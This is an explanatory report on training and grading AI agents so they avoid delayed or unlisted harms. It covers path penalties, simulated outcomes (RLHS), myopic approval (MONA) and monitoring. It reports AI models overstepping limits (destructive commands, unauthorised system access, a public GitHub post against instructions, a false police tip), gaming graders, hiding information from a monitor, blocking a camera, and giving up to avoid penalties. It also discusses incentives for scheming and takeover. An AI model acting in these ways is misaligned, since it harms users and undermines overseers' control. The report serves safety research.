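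Suppose four agents try to speed up the test suite from the earlier example, and two of them delete the backup job. Passing the tests earns 1, and Φ is −1 for a deletion and 0 otherwise:

| Rollouts that pass the tests | β | Reward if deleted | Reward if kept | Effect on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Less likely |
| None | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Less likely |
| Only the two that deleted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | More likely |
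| Only the two that deleted | 2 | −1 | 0 | Less likely |

When deletion doesn't affect the tests, even a small penalty works. When deletion gets the tests to pass, the covariance is negative (−0.25 here), and a small penalty only slows the spread of deletion. Li and Shi aim their penalties at "outcome-neutral" rules, which don't determine whether the task succeeds. But shortcuts often raise apparent success, so the harder case is probably common.

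If all four rollouts delete the job, Φ doesn't vary and the agent learns nothing from the penalty either. Li and Shi built a task to show how hard this can be to fix. To write to a protected file, the agent first had to read an access-control file and request access. If it skipped a step, the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its prompt, so it never earned credit for reading it. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended at zero success. Adding one scripted demonstration of the right steps to the training was enough for perfect success on new versions of the task.

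### Fewer destructive commands on Terminal-Bench

Li and Shi then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on Terminal-Bench. Each turn is a real shell command in a container, and the environment flags destructive ones, such as deleting whole folders or dropping a database. They ran five seeds (repeat training runs) with the penalty and five without:

| | With the penalty | Outcome reward only |
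|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |
| Task success | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |

The penalized agent broke a rule about once every 20 productive actions, while the other agent broke nearly one per productive action. So the penalized agent did not become safer by doing less. The difference in success between the two agents is well within the variation between seeds.

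However, the low success rate makes this an easy test for the penalty. When hardly any rollout solves the task, destructive shortcuts rarely earn an outcome reward that the penalty has to outweigh. A stronger model would more often complete the task with a destructive command, and the covariance would then work against the penalty. Li and Shi expect the benefit to persist at higher success rates and say the next step is to test this.

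### Doing nothing as the safest policy

An agent that is only penalized does best by doing nothing, which Li and Shi call the *inaction trap*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, penalizing each step that produced an error and giving no reward for finishing a proof. Success fell to almost zero on all three seeds. When they added a credit for valid steps, success still collapsed on two seeds but reached 100% on the third.

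A made-up example shows how penalties can teach an agent to give up, and what can prevent it. Suppose a task needs ten commands, each command has a 2% chance of breaking a rule, and each violation carries a penalty of 0.5. The expected penalty for trying is 0.1, and doing nothing earns 0. If success earns 1 and the agent succeeds 30% of the time, the expected reward for trying is 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2. If it succeeds 5% of the time, the expected reward is −0.05, and training pushes the agent towards giving up even though success is still rewarded. A credit of 0.02 for each command that follows the rules would add about 0.2, making trying better than doing nothing again.

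In FavorBench, a penalty had a similar effect on one owner, who approved a safe change but never made it. Li and Shi's four design rules are meant to prevent this:

| Design rule | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Penalize specific acts that a program can verify, never a lack of progress | The agent avoids unproductive steps by taking no steps |
| Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act | The agent stops trying |
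| Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant act | Learning is slower and less stable |
| Make sure the agent sometimes performs the compliant act, and that it can't fake it | The credit never applies, or the agent learns to game it |

Li and Shi phase out the credits because an agent that still receives them after learning the rules drifts towards long episodes full of needless compliance.

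Their last rule also excludes using a language model to judge violations. In a customer-service setting, Li and Shi had a 1.7-billion-parameter model judge its own actions and used its verdicts as penalties. It caught every violation that the rule engine caught, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false. Agents trained this way broke about 0.94 rules per episode and solved no tasks, compared with 0.38 violations and 33% success for agents trained with the rule engine. The rule engine did better, but not reliably. Its 33% success rate has a standard deviation of 47 points over three seeds, which fits one run that solved everything and two that solved nothing.

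### Codex's simulated user

OpenAI has trained its coding agent, Codex, with a reward of this kind. Codex works in folders that people may be editing at the same time. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they found a user's edits. An ordinary instruction such as "clean the folder" can also lead to commands that permanently delete work.

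OpenAI therefore added a simulated user that made conflicting edits while the agent worked during reinforcement learning. The agent received a positive reward if it did not revert those edits during the rollout. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describe the same training for the next two models.

OpenAI rewarded restraint, whereas RLVP penalizes violations, but the two are equivalent when rollouts are compared within a group. Under either scheme, leaving the edits alone scores one point more than reverting them, and subtracting the group average removes the remaining difference between the schemes. An agent that does nothing also reverts nothing, so the reward for the coding task still has to keep it working.

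The simulated user also acts as the harmed party within the environment. A real user might not notice a lost edit until the next day, but here the loss affects the reward before the episode ends.

To measure the effect, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75 and GPT-5.2-Codex 0.76. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a post by the blogger thezvi, gives 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. That was the largest gain, but for that model OpenAI also added a prompt to its command-line tool telling the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user. Each version also differed from the last in many other ways, so the scores don't show how much the simulated user contributed. The test covers the same kind of harm as the training, so higher scores don't show that the models became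 more careful in general.

Later figures suggest that the gains may not have lasted. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), citing OpenAI's June 2026 card for GPT-5.6, reports that the Sol model behaved destructively at a rate of 0.019% in internal simulation, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. These rates can't be compared directly with the avoidance test results, but a sixfold rise between successive models shows that such gains don't automatically last.

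Rates this low also make the act hard to train away. If 0.019% is a rate per rollout, only about one in 660 groups of eight rollouts would contain a destructive one, and a penalty would have no effect in the others. In Li and Shi's tests, agents trained on outcomes alone broke rules in nearly every episode, so there were many violations to penalize. A simulated user who keeps making conflicting edits helps by provoking the act more often than ordinary work would.

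### Acts that nobody listed

According to the card that Vaughan quotes, Sol tended towards "assuming that actions are allowed unless they are explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". A model with that habit would treat a list of penalties as a complete list of what to avoid. A penalty for deleting backup jobs would not discourage it from shortening how long backups are kept, which could lose the same data.

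Li and Shi identified their penalties by hand from the rules of each domain, and they call finding them automatically an open problem. They made some progress on the chained file tasks by replacing the hand-written rules with three general ones, which rely only on the environment's error codes and on whether each tool observes, changes, verifies or finishes something. Training was almost as efficient as with the hand-written rules.

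However, general rules did badly in simulated airline customer service. The agent could most easily avoid breaking the rule "confirm before calling" by making no risky calls, and it soon stopped acting. Rules drawn from the airline's policy prevented this but did no better on average than the outcome reward alone. The agent still had difficulty deciding which of the permitted changes the customer wanted, and a rule that settled this would amount to a full description of the task.

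### Checking everything the agent changed

Developers can instead list what the agent may change and count any other change as a violation, so that nobody has to think of protecting backups specifically. Two papers from 2026 show that current graders are far from doing this.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines the programs that grade agents on two benchmarks. Abrich edited correct runs by hand to add an action nobody had asked for, then checked whether the grader still passed them. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests to three coworkers who haven't paid for a work dinner. When the edited run sent one request twice, the task's tests still passed, because they matched requests to people without counting the requests. In six of the 48 AppWorld tasks he tried, the tests accepted a duplicate that had changed the data.

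This would carry over into training, because three published methods compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests and report training on a set of tasks that appears to include the dinner task. Under those methods, the duplicate would earn the same maximum reward as the correct run. Abrich points out that such a reward neither encourages nor discourages duplicates. But training might still favour resending a request whenever the agent isn't sure the first one went through, if that habit helps it complete more tasks. The problem is realistic, since 29 failed runs in AppWorld's own baseline tests issued the same payment request twice.

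On WorkArena, which uses office forms in a web browser, the grader relied on a script in the page to detect changes to fields outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which can erase the script's record. When Abrich ran the grader once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field.

Abrich fixed the AppWorld tests by adding one count for each of the two affected task types. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed every correct run. But he had repaired only the loophole he knew about. When he reran the tests on older agent runs, they still passed one in which the agent had started playing music without being asked. He also picked his edits by hand, so we can't tell from them how often agents make such changes.

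*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures that frequency and describes a more general check. Its benchmark has 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the writes (changes to stored data) that the user has authorised. A program extracts every successful write from the agent's record, replays them to see whether the task succeeded, and then computes:

unauthorised writes = writes the agent made − (writes the user authorised + routine bookkeeping)

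The verdict does not rely on a language model. Eleven models ran each task once, and 15.2% of the runs included an unauthorised write. In typical cases, an agent answered a customer's email but also commented on a linked internal ticket, or cancelled a whole series of meetings instead of one. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each completed about 88% of tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

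Among runs counted as meeting the user's goal, the reported share with an unauthorised write is 12.8%. This overstates how often an agent completes a task but also makes unauthorised changes, because 45 of the tasks have no goal to meet and every run on them counts as successful. In those tasks, the request fits several possible targets and the agent should ask which one the user means. On the other 156 tasks, the share is 4.1%.

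These results come from finished models, but a developer could use the count of unauthorised writes as the path score Φ. The table compares that with a penalty on listed acts, for harms from earlier cases:

| What the agent does | Penalty on listed acts | Penalty on unauthorised writes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a backup job while speeding up tests | Only if somebody listed it | Yes |
| Comments on an internal ticket nobody mentioned | Only if somebody listed it | Yes |
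| Sends the same email reply twice | If a rule forbids repeats | Probably not |
| Stores a tax rate that later changes | No | No |
| Writes tangled code | No | No |

The formula would probably miss the duplicate reply because it treats the agent's writes as a set, so two identical writes count once. Counting the copies would fix this, as it did in AppWorld.

The tax rate and the tangled code would escape the penalty for a different reason. The user asked the agent to edit the invoice page, so the edit is authorised, and the harm comes from how the agent did it. A list of permitted changes catches damage outside the job, no matter when that damage would have appeared, but not delayed harm from doing the job badly. Someone also has to write a list for each task, and if it is too narrow, the agent loses reward for changes the job needs.

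### Whether caution carries over to other harms

Training on some harms might make an agent more careful about others, so that nobody would have to list every harm. OpenAI researchers tested a similar idea in conversations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic scenarios that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction, sensitivity to risk and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small share of these scenarios into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the result with a model given the same amount of training without them.

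The trained model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which included tests of deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a grader) and harmful behaviour by agents. If each benchmark were an independent coin flip, 44 or more wins would be extremely unlikely. But all 53 compare the same two models, so one broad difference between them, such as a more cautious tone, could affect many of the results.

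In one further experiment, a model trained only on health conversations also improved on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health. In another, a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health tests that used doctors' criteria. The training also made the model harder to push into harmful behaviour with adversarial prompts, and the model resisted later training on bad medical advice better than a comparison model did. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that ordinary training may explain part of that last difference, because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning.

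This is the best evidence here that trained habits spread, and it comes from the company that built the model. The evidence is from conversations in which a grader can recognise a bad answer by reading it. Graders often can't recognise a delayed harm this way, and none of the described tests checks for consequences weeks after an action. General caution could still help if the agent can foresee such harms. For example, an agent that habitually asks what could go wrong might check how often tax rates change before storing one, even without a rule about it.

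Bad habits can also spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues started from earlier findings that models trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can behave badly in unrelated settings. An agent rewarded in training for shortcuts that no penalty covers may become less careful elsewhere.

An agent may also behave well on the penalized acts because it has learned to work out what the grader penalizes. Such an agent would not be cautious about harms that carry no penalty. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training selects for reasoning about the reward itself. In that model, more varied training makes such reasoning more likely to become dominant, even when it is rare at the start. If real training works the same way, which a toy model can't establish, adding penalties in many different environments would cover more harms but could also favour agents that care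 only about the penalties.

Li and Shi's setup could test which kind of caution an agent learns. A developer could penalize some destructive commands, such as deleting folders, and leave others, such as dropping databases, unpenalized. If the agent also ran the unpenalized commands less often, its caution would have spread beyond the penalized ones. Li and Shi evaluated their agents on new tasks, but with the same rules they used in training.

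## Grading on predicted consequences: RLHS and MONA

A list of forbidden acts or permitted changes would miss the stored tax rate, but a grader that predicted the edit's consequences might object the same day. Two methods from January 2025 build such predictions into training. RLHS, developed at Princeton University, simulates the later outcome and shows it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. MONA, developed at Google DeepMind, has an overseer rate how useful each step looks for the future, and later events don't change that step's reward. Their developers disagree about whether a grader should see outcomes.

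### Why ratings reward pleasing advice

Companies often train chatbots on ratings that people give when a conversation ends. Users haven't yet seen the results of the chatbot's advice, so their ratings depend on what they expect to happen, and the chatbot has just shaped that expectation. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three in the shop has it. The customer will be happier at the end of the conversation if the chatbot claims that one of them does than if it tells the truth, so training on those ratings favours lying.

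In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in simulated advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of three options, while the user had to ask about them. A user who chose nothing scored 0, and one whose choice lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,600 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,200 scored 0.75.

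A large language model played the users. When Liang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate ratings in the shopping setting, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the users' true score was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing.

### Showing the evaluator what happens next

RLHS adds a simulated outcome between the advice and the rating:

1. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and then picks one of the three options or none.
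2. A *world model*, a language model that predicts events, simulates the result, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
3. The simulated user compares two such conversations, knowing how each turned out, and chooses the better one.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of advice that users preferred.

Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. When Llama-2-7B was trained with simulated outcomes, its satisfaction rating in the shopping setting was only 0.41, but the users' true score rose to +0.18. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with simulated outcomes said that none did.

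They then tested two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each participant received a product requirement, asked a chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy one. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and could keep or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
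| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots, because the gap appeared only after people learned what they had bought.

The effect also extended beyond shopping. On a standard set of tests for false statements, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.50 after training with simulated outcomes.

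### When the simulation is wrong

A simulator can be wrong quite often and still discourage lying. Suppose a customer who believes a lie buys the television. If the simulator correctly reports that it lacks 8K, the customer gives a rating of 1, and if it wrongly reports 8K, the rating is 5. An honest answer earns 3 because the customer leaves without a television. When the simulator is right with probability *q*, the lie earns on average:

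q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q

At *q* = 0.8 the lie's reward is 1.8, well below the honest answer's, and lying gets the higher reward only when *q* is under 0.5. The simulator's mistakes add noise, but the chatbot can't cause them, because the world model predicts the television's features without reading the conversation. Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by using Llama-2-7B as the world model. The users' true score was +0.12, compared with +0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 with none.

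Consistent omissions are more serious than random errors. If a simulator never includes a change in tax rates, *q* is zero for the stored rate, and the evaluator approves it just as a live user would.

Liang and colleagues prove that a long enough simulation brings ratings as close as desired to those of an evaluator who can see the whole future. If the simulation covers N steps and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, the share of possible reward that falls outside it is at most γ^(N+1). With γ at 0.9 a month, a three-month simulation leaves out up to 66% and a two-year simulation up to 7%. The experiments didn't test the effect of simulation length, because a buyer discovers the wrong resolution as soon as the television is switched on.

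The protection against manipulation probably also works better for advice than for agents' work. A television has the same resolution whatever the chatbot claims, but future invoices depend on the code the agent wrote. A simulator would have to read that code, and the agent could learn to write code that the simulator wrongly predicts will work. In their peer-reviewed 2026 paper, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complex processes with several stages. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) uses simulated long-term consequences to refine rewards for safety more broadly. It reports an average win rate above 70% on benchmarks against the strongest competing method.

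### MONA: judging each step without waiting

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, *multi-step reward hacking*. This is when an agent follows an undesired plan that scores well, and at least two of the plan's steps are each necessary for the score but not sufficient alone. Rohin Shah, the senior author, expects episodes to last a week or a month at most.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, like TEV's return-to-go, gives an early step in a dishonest plan credit for the payoff at the end. MONA, short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, cuts off the later rewards and adds an approval term:

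credit for action *t* = r_t + a_t

Here r_t is the action's own reward and a_t is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a fixed rule, and may take into account the agent's explanation or research the question at length. But the overseer must not base the approval on what the action led to.

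Farquhar and colleagues trained a Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. That score counted for a tenth as much as passing the tests. With made-up pass rates, the credits look like this:

| | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
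|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Correct but trivial tests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests by 0.4. Under MONA the credits are equal, so training gives the agent no reason to make its own tests easier. This holds even if the overseer doesn't notice that the tests are trivial.

### What the agents learned

| Environment | Ordinary training | MONA |
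|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | Trivial tests and code that fails better ones | Better tests and better code, but a lower measured score |
| Deciding loans without using nationality | Hides nationality in the wording of a summary | Ignores nationality |
| Pushing a box into a hole under a camera | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | Pushes in one box |

In the loan environment, the agent must first summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions depended on nationality, which it conveyed by describing the same finances more or less favourably. The MONA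 agent made the correct decision about 70% of the time, the most possible without information about nationality.

The result matters for path penalties because the agent avoided the penalized act and still did what the penalty was meant to prevent. But the penalty may not have caused the concealment. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding mentions of nationality, the agent still hid nationality. They think the model already avoided mentioning it before this training.

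The camera environment is a small grid world. Each box earns 1 point, each move loses 0.01, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If blocking the camera and fetching a second box takes 20 extra moves, the agent loses 0.2 points for the moves and gains 1 for the box. An agent finds this strategy if it optimises over many steps, but not if it optimises one step at a time.

Two of these tests have only two steps, and the third is a toy problem. All three were designed to bring out this kind of cheating. They provide good evidence that the mechanism works but little evidence of how often such plans arise in day-long tasks.

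### Good plans that the overseer can't foresee

MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have disapproved, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it.

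How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's approval equals the true future value under the best play. If the approval instead reflects the future value under an expert's play, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. An agent can therefore surpass its overseer, but it has no incentive to learn plans whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems, because developers can still detect and correct most cheating. They propose it mainly for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

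Good approval may be hard to obtain in practice. A follow-up paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), first confirmed the original contrast from the released data. The ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with two simple classifiers that predicted whether an action would lead to intended or cheating behaviour. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

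Heath, an independent researcher, attributes this mostly to too little training. The new runs used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations ran only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has few chances to cheat. Heath says that with longer training the agent might do the task properly or start cheating again.

### Whether the grader should see outcomes

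In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on a simulated outcome. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision, and the result became the approval. The cheating came back, as the agent learned to word the summary so that the frozen model would implicitly use nationality.

The MONA paper warns that when a grader looks at outcomes, even simulated ones as in RLHS, early steps again earn credit for setting up a result that scores well. It places methods on a scale from approval based on the overseer's own prediction, which it considers among the safest, to replaying the whole task and observing the reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Grading on simulated outcomes is near the unsafe end.

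But MONA does not prevent deception like the television salesman's, because misleading a customer takes only one step, and an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to make that step look as good as possible. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in the programming environment, where their agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. They expect such tricks to be easier to catch than long plans, and suggest making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. RLHS reduces one-step deception by revealing the facts, but it does not remove the incentive for multi-step plans, as MONA does.

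### What a longer reach also rewards

Longer episodes let training penalize an agent for a disk that fails on day 21, but they also let it reward a plan that takes 21 days to succeed, which could include influencing the grader. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their setting, an ordinarily trained agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the approval it receives.

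In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers episodes that last a calendar month, with training that punishes an agent for ignoring consequences a month away. An agent that wants only a high reward for the episode would then have a reason to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt would raise its reward within the month. Most such attempts would take too long to help an agent whose episode lasted five minutes.

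Carlsmith adds that month-long episodes don't directly reward goals that reach past the month, since no update can depend on what happens after the episode. If an agent gave up reward this month to achieve something years later, training would make that behaviour less likely. The exception is an agent that seeks high reward during training to protect its distant goal, because it gives up no reward. The same argument applies whether episodes last five minutes or a year.

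He still thinks longer episodes make such distant goals somewhat more likely. Agents trained on them would get more practice reasoning about long-term consequences and predict them better, and a distant goal could build on those skills. He also suspects that an agent trained to care about a month is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes, but says he can't justify this intuition.

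Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, examines agents that seek reward on the episode and how long they believe that episode to be. An agent that gets its reward after building one training environment has too little time to disempower anyone. If an agent treats its whole deployment as one episode, taking over becomes a more plausible way to earn a high reward. The risk depends on how long the agent believes its episode to be once it has the means to do harm, which could differ from the length its developers set.

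Redwood Research also describes agents that care only about the credit for their current action. When a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, every action receives the same credit, so such an agent behaves exactly like one that seeks reward for the whole episode. MONA gives actions different credits, so it favours agents that care about one action at a time. These might be safer, since seizing power with a single action is nearly impossible. But Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring, because an agent might still cooperate with itself across actions towards a takeover that benefited it at every step.

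According to the same analysis, simply training away the agents that get caught is risky. An agent that openly grabs reward is fairly easy to notice, but training against it could produce one that gives up reward to avoid attention, which would be much harder to find.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, reports that current agents often hard-code answers to automated tests or exploit the tests, and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. MONA would not prevent many of these tricks, because they fit within a single step.

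### Leaving delayed harm to the overseer

Shortening the optimisation removes the reward for long dishonest plans, but it also removes the automatic penalty for delayed harm. The agent no longer loses anything when the disk fails, so any penalty has to come from what the overseer foresaw. The table applies each approach to cases from earlier in the report, with the last two taken from Farquhar and colleagues:

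| What the agent does | Ordinary training on a long episode | Simulated outcomes | Approval of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the backup job | Penalized if the loss appears before the end and the grader counts it | Penalized if the simulation includes a failed disk | Penalized if the overseer knows what the job is for |
| Stores a tax rate | Penalized if the rate changes before the end and the grader checks the invoices | Penalized if the simulation changes the rate | Penalized if the overseer thinks about future rates |
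| Writes itself easy tests | Rewarded | Rewarded if the outcome depends on those tests | Not rewarded |
| Finds a good plan that nobody understands | Rewarded | Rewarded if the simulation predicts the success | Not rewarded |

The first two rows differ in how much harm an overseer's ignorance causes. Suppose the overseer doesn't know what the backup job does and neither approves nor disapproves of deleting it. If the faster tests bring a reward only later, MONA gives the deletion no credit, so training doesn't encourage it. Storing the tax rate makes the page faster immediately, so an overseer who sees only the speed will approve, and training will make the shortcut more common. MONA therefore protects better against harm done for a later reward than against harm that looks like good work.

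Carlsmith has a related concern about grading short episodes on their expected long-term results. An evaluator might be able to predict that an agent's work will make a company successful in three years but not whether it will also harm outsiders. A reward based on the actual results could reflect those harms, provided somebody counted them. He also doubts that year-long episodes are practical, so forecasts may be the only way to grade slow outcomes.

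Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue in a blog post, also titled *MONA*, that people can judge a single action more easily than a long series of them. One commenter asked whether agents would learn actions that look good to the judges and accomplish nothing. Another replied that it is easier to fool a person about the end result of a task that took weeks than about one step. That is plausible for deception, since a long task gives an agent more chances to hide its mistakes. It is less convincing for the tax rate, where nobody is hiding anything and the end result would expose the error if it came late enough.

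MONA also allows a compromise. The agent can optimise over the next M steps and rely on approval for everything after them:

credit for action *t* = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + … + γ^M·r_{t+M} + a_{t+M+1}

In the camera environment, Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the overseer's judgement and found that a longer stretch could make up for them. Even with large errors, some value of M produced an agent that did the task well without cheating. When M was too small, the agent couldn't do the task, and when it was too large, the agent learned to block the camera. For the backup job, a developer would need an M long enough to reach the disk failure but too short for the agent to gain by misleading the grader. No such M exists if, as might happen in real work, a dishonest plan takes an afternoon and the disk takes three weeks to fail.

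## Effects outside the sandbox: OpenAI's long-running model and closed training

A harm that occurs after the episode, and that the overseer didn't predict, can still affect training if the developer later learns of it and uses it to train the next version. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case involving a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model acted outside the environment it had permission to work in. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, so the company paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access.

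### A result that outlived its withdrawal

One incident took place during an evaluation on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

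OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several participants had already read it. Six successive world records cite it, at 3,030, 2,990, 2,930, 2,925, 2,900 and 2,890 steps. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest. Opus 4.7 used the discovery in its entry and credited the source.

This did not harm the contest, but OpenAI lost the choice of whether and when to publish, and a competitor's model benefited. The same sequence would have been much worse if an agent had posted customer records, because closing the page would not have deleted the copies people had already made.

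If the run had been a training episode, a grader that inspected only the final state could have missed the problem, because the submission had been withdrawn by then. A longer episode might have made matters worse, since six records in a row are good evidence that the method works, and a reward for useful results could have risen with each one. A check on whether the model followed the instruction to post only to Slack would have caught the submission when the model made it.

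### Turning incidents into training

OpenAI used the failures it had observed to write adversarial evaluations, test scenarios designed to provoke similar behaviour. It reports that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures. It also doesn't say whether the model trained on the scenarios themselves. If the model did, a better score on them would be weak evidence about its behaviour in other situations.

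OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts. When it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. Longer training episodes probably help directly with this, because an agent can't practise keeping to an instruction for ten hours in a rollout that lasts ten minutes. OpenAI doesn't attribute the GitHub submission to forgetting, and the model may have given the contest's instructions priority.

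A grader can use the record of what the agent did to check whether it followed an instruction. The training environment therefore doesn't have to simulate who would have read the GitHub page or what they would have done with it. But, like a list of penalties, this check protects only against harms that somebody thought to forbid.

Developers can get some of the missing instructions from incidents. Suppose an agent deletes a backup job, the disk fails three weeks later, and an engineer finds the deletion in the server's logs. The developer could then build a training server where deleting a backup job is again the quickest way to speed up the tests, and have the grader check at the end of each episode whether the job still exists. An agent that deletes the job would be penalized at the end of a forty-minute episode, and the three-week wait would happen only once, before this training begins.

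This amounts to a slower loop around ordinary training, in which people find a failure in real use and change what the next version trains on. Nothing in this loop penalizes the original deletion, and the model that made it may be out of service by then. The next version learns only from a reconstruction of the failure, so it might learn to keep jobs labelled "backup" and still delete one with an obscure name.

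Cursor's live training relies on users' judgments, whereas OpenAI's staff had to find each failure and write a scenario for it. OpenAI's method is slower but can cover harms that no user complained about. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) lists investigations of such incidents among the evidence developers should have before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run.

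### Noticing the harm

The GitHub submission was easy to notice because it was public. Other incidents have taken much longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case, a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, only in August. By then it had released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, too early to apply any lesson from the incident to them before release.

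Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, but less severe cases kept appearing. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude sent a false tip to the police on 18 July and that Anthropic found out 72 days later, on 28 September.

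Monitoring agents as they work can remove some of this delay. According to OpenAI, checking single actions is not enough, because the long-running model once tried to obtain other systems' private solutions through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads the whole rollout and can pause the session. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity.

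That test is encouraging but narrow, because the replayed situations came from the failures that had prompted the safeguards. The replays also couldn't reproduce the original behaviour exactly. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out, so its low severity may be partly due to luck.

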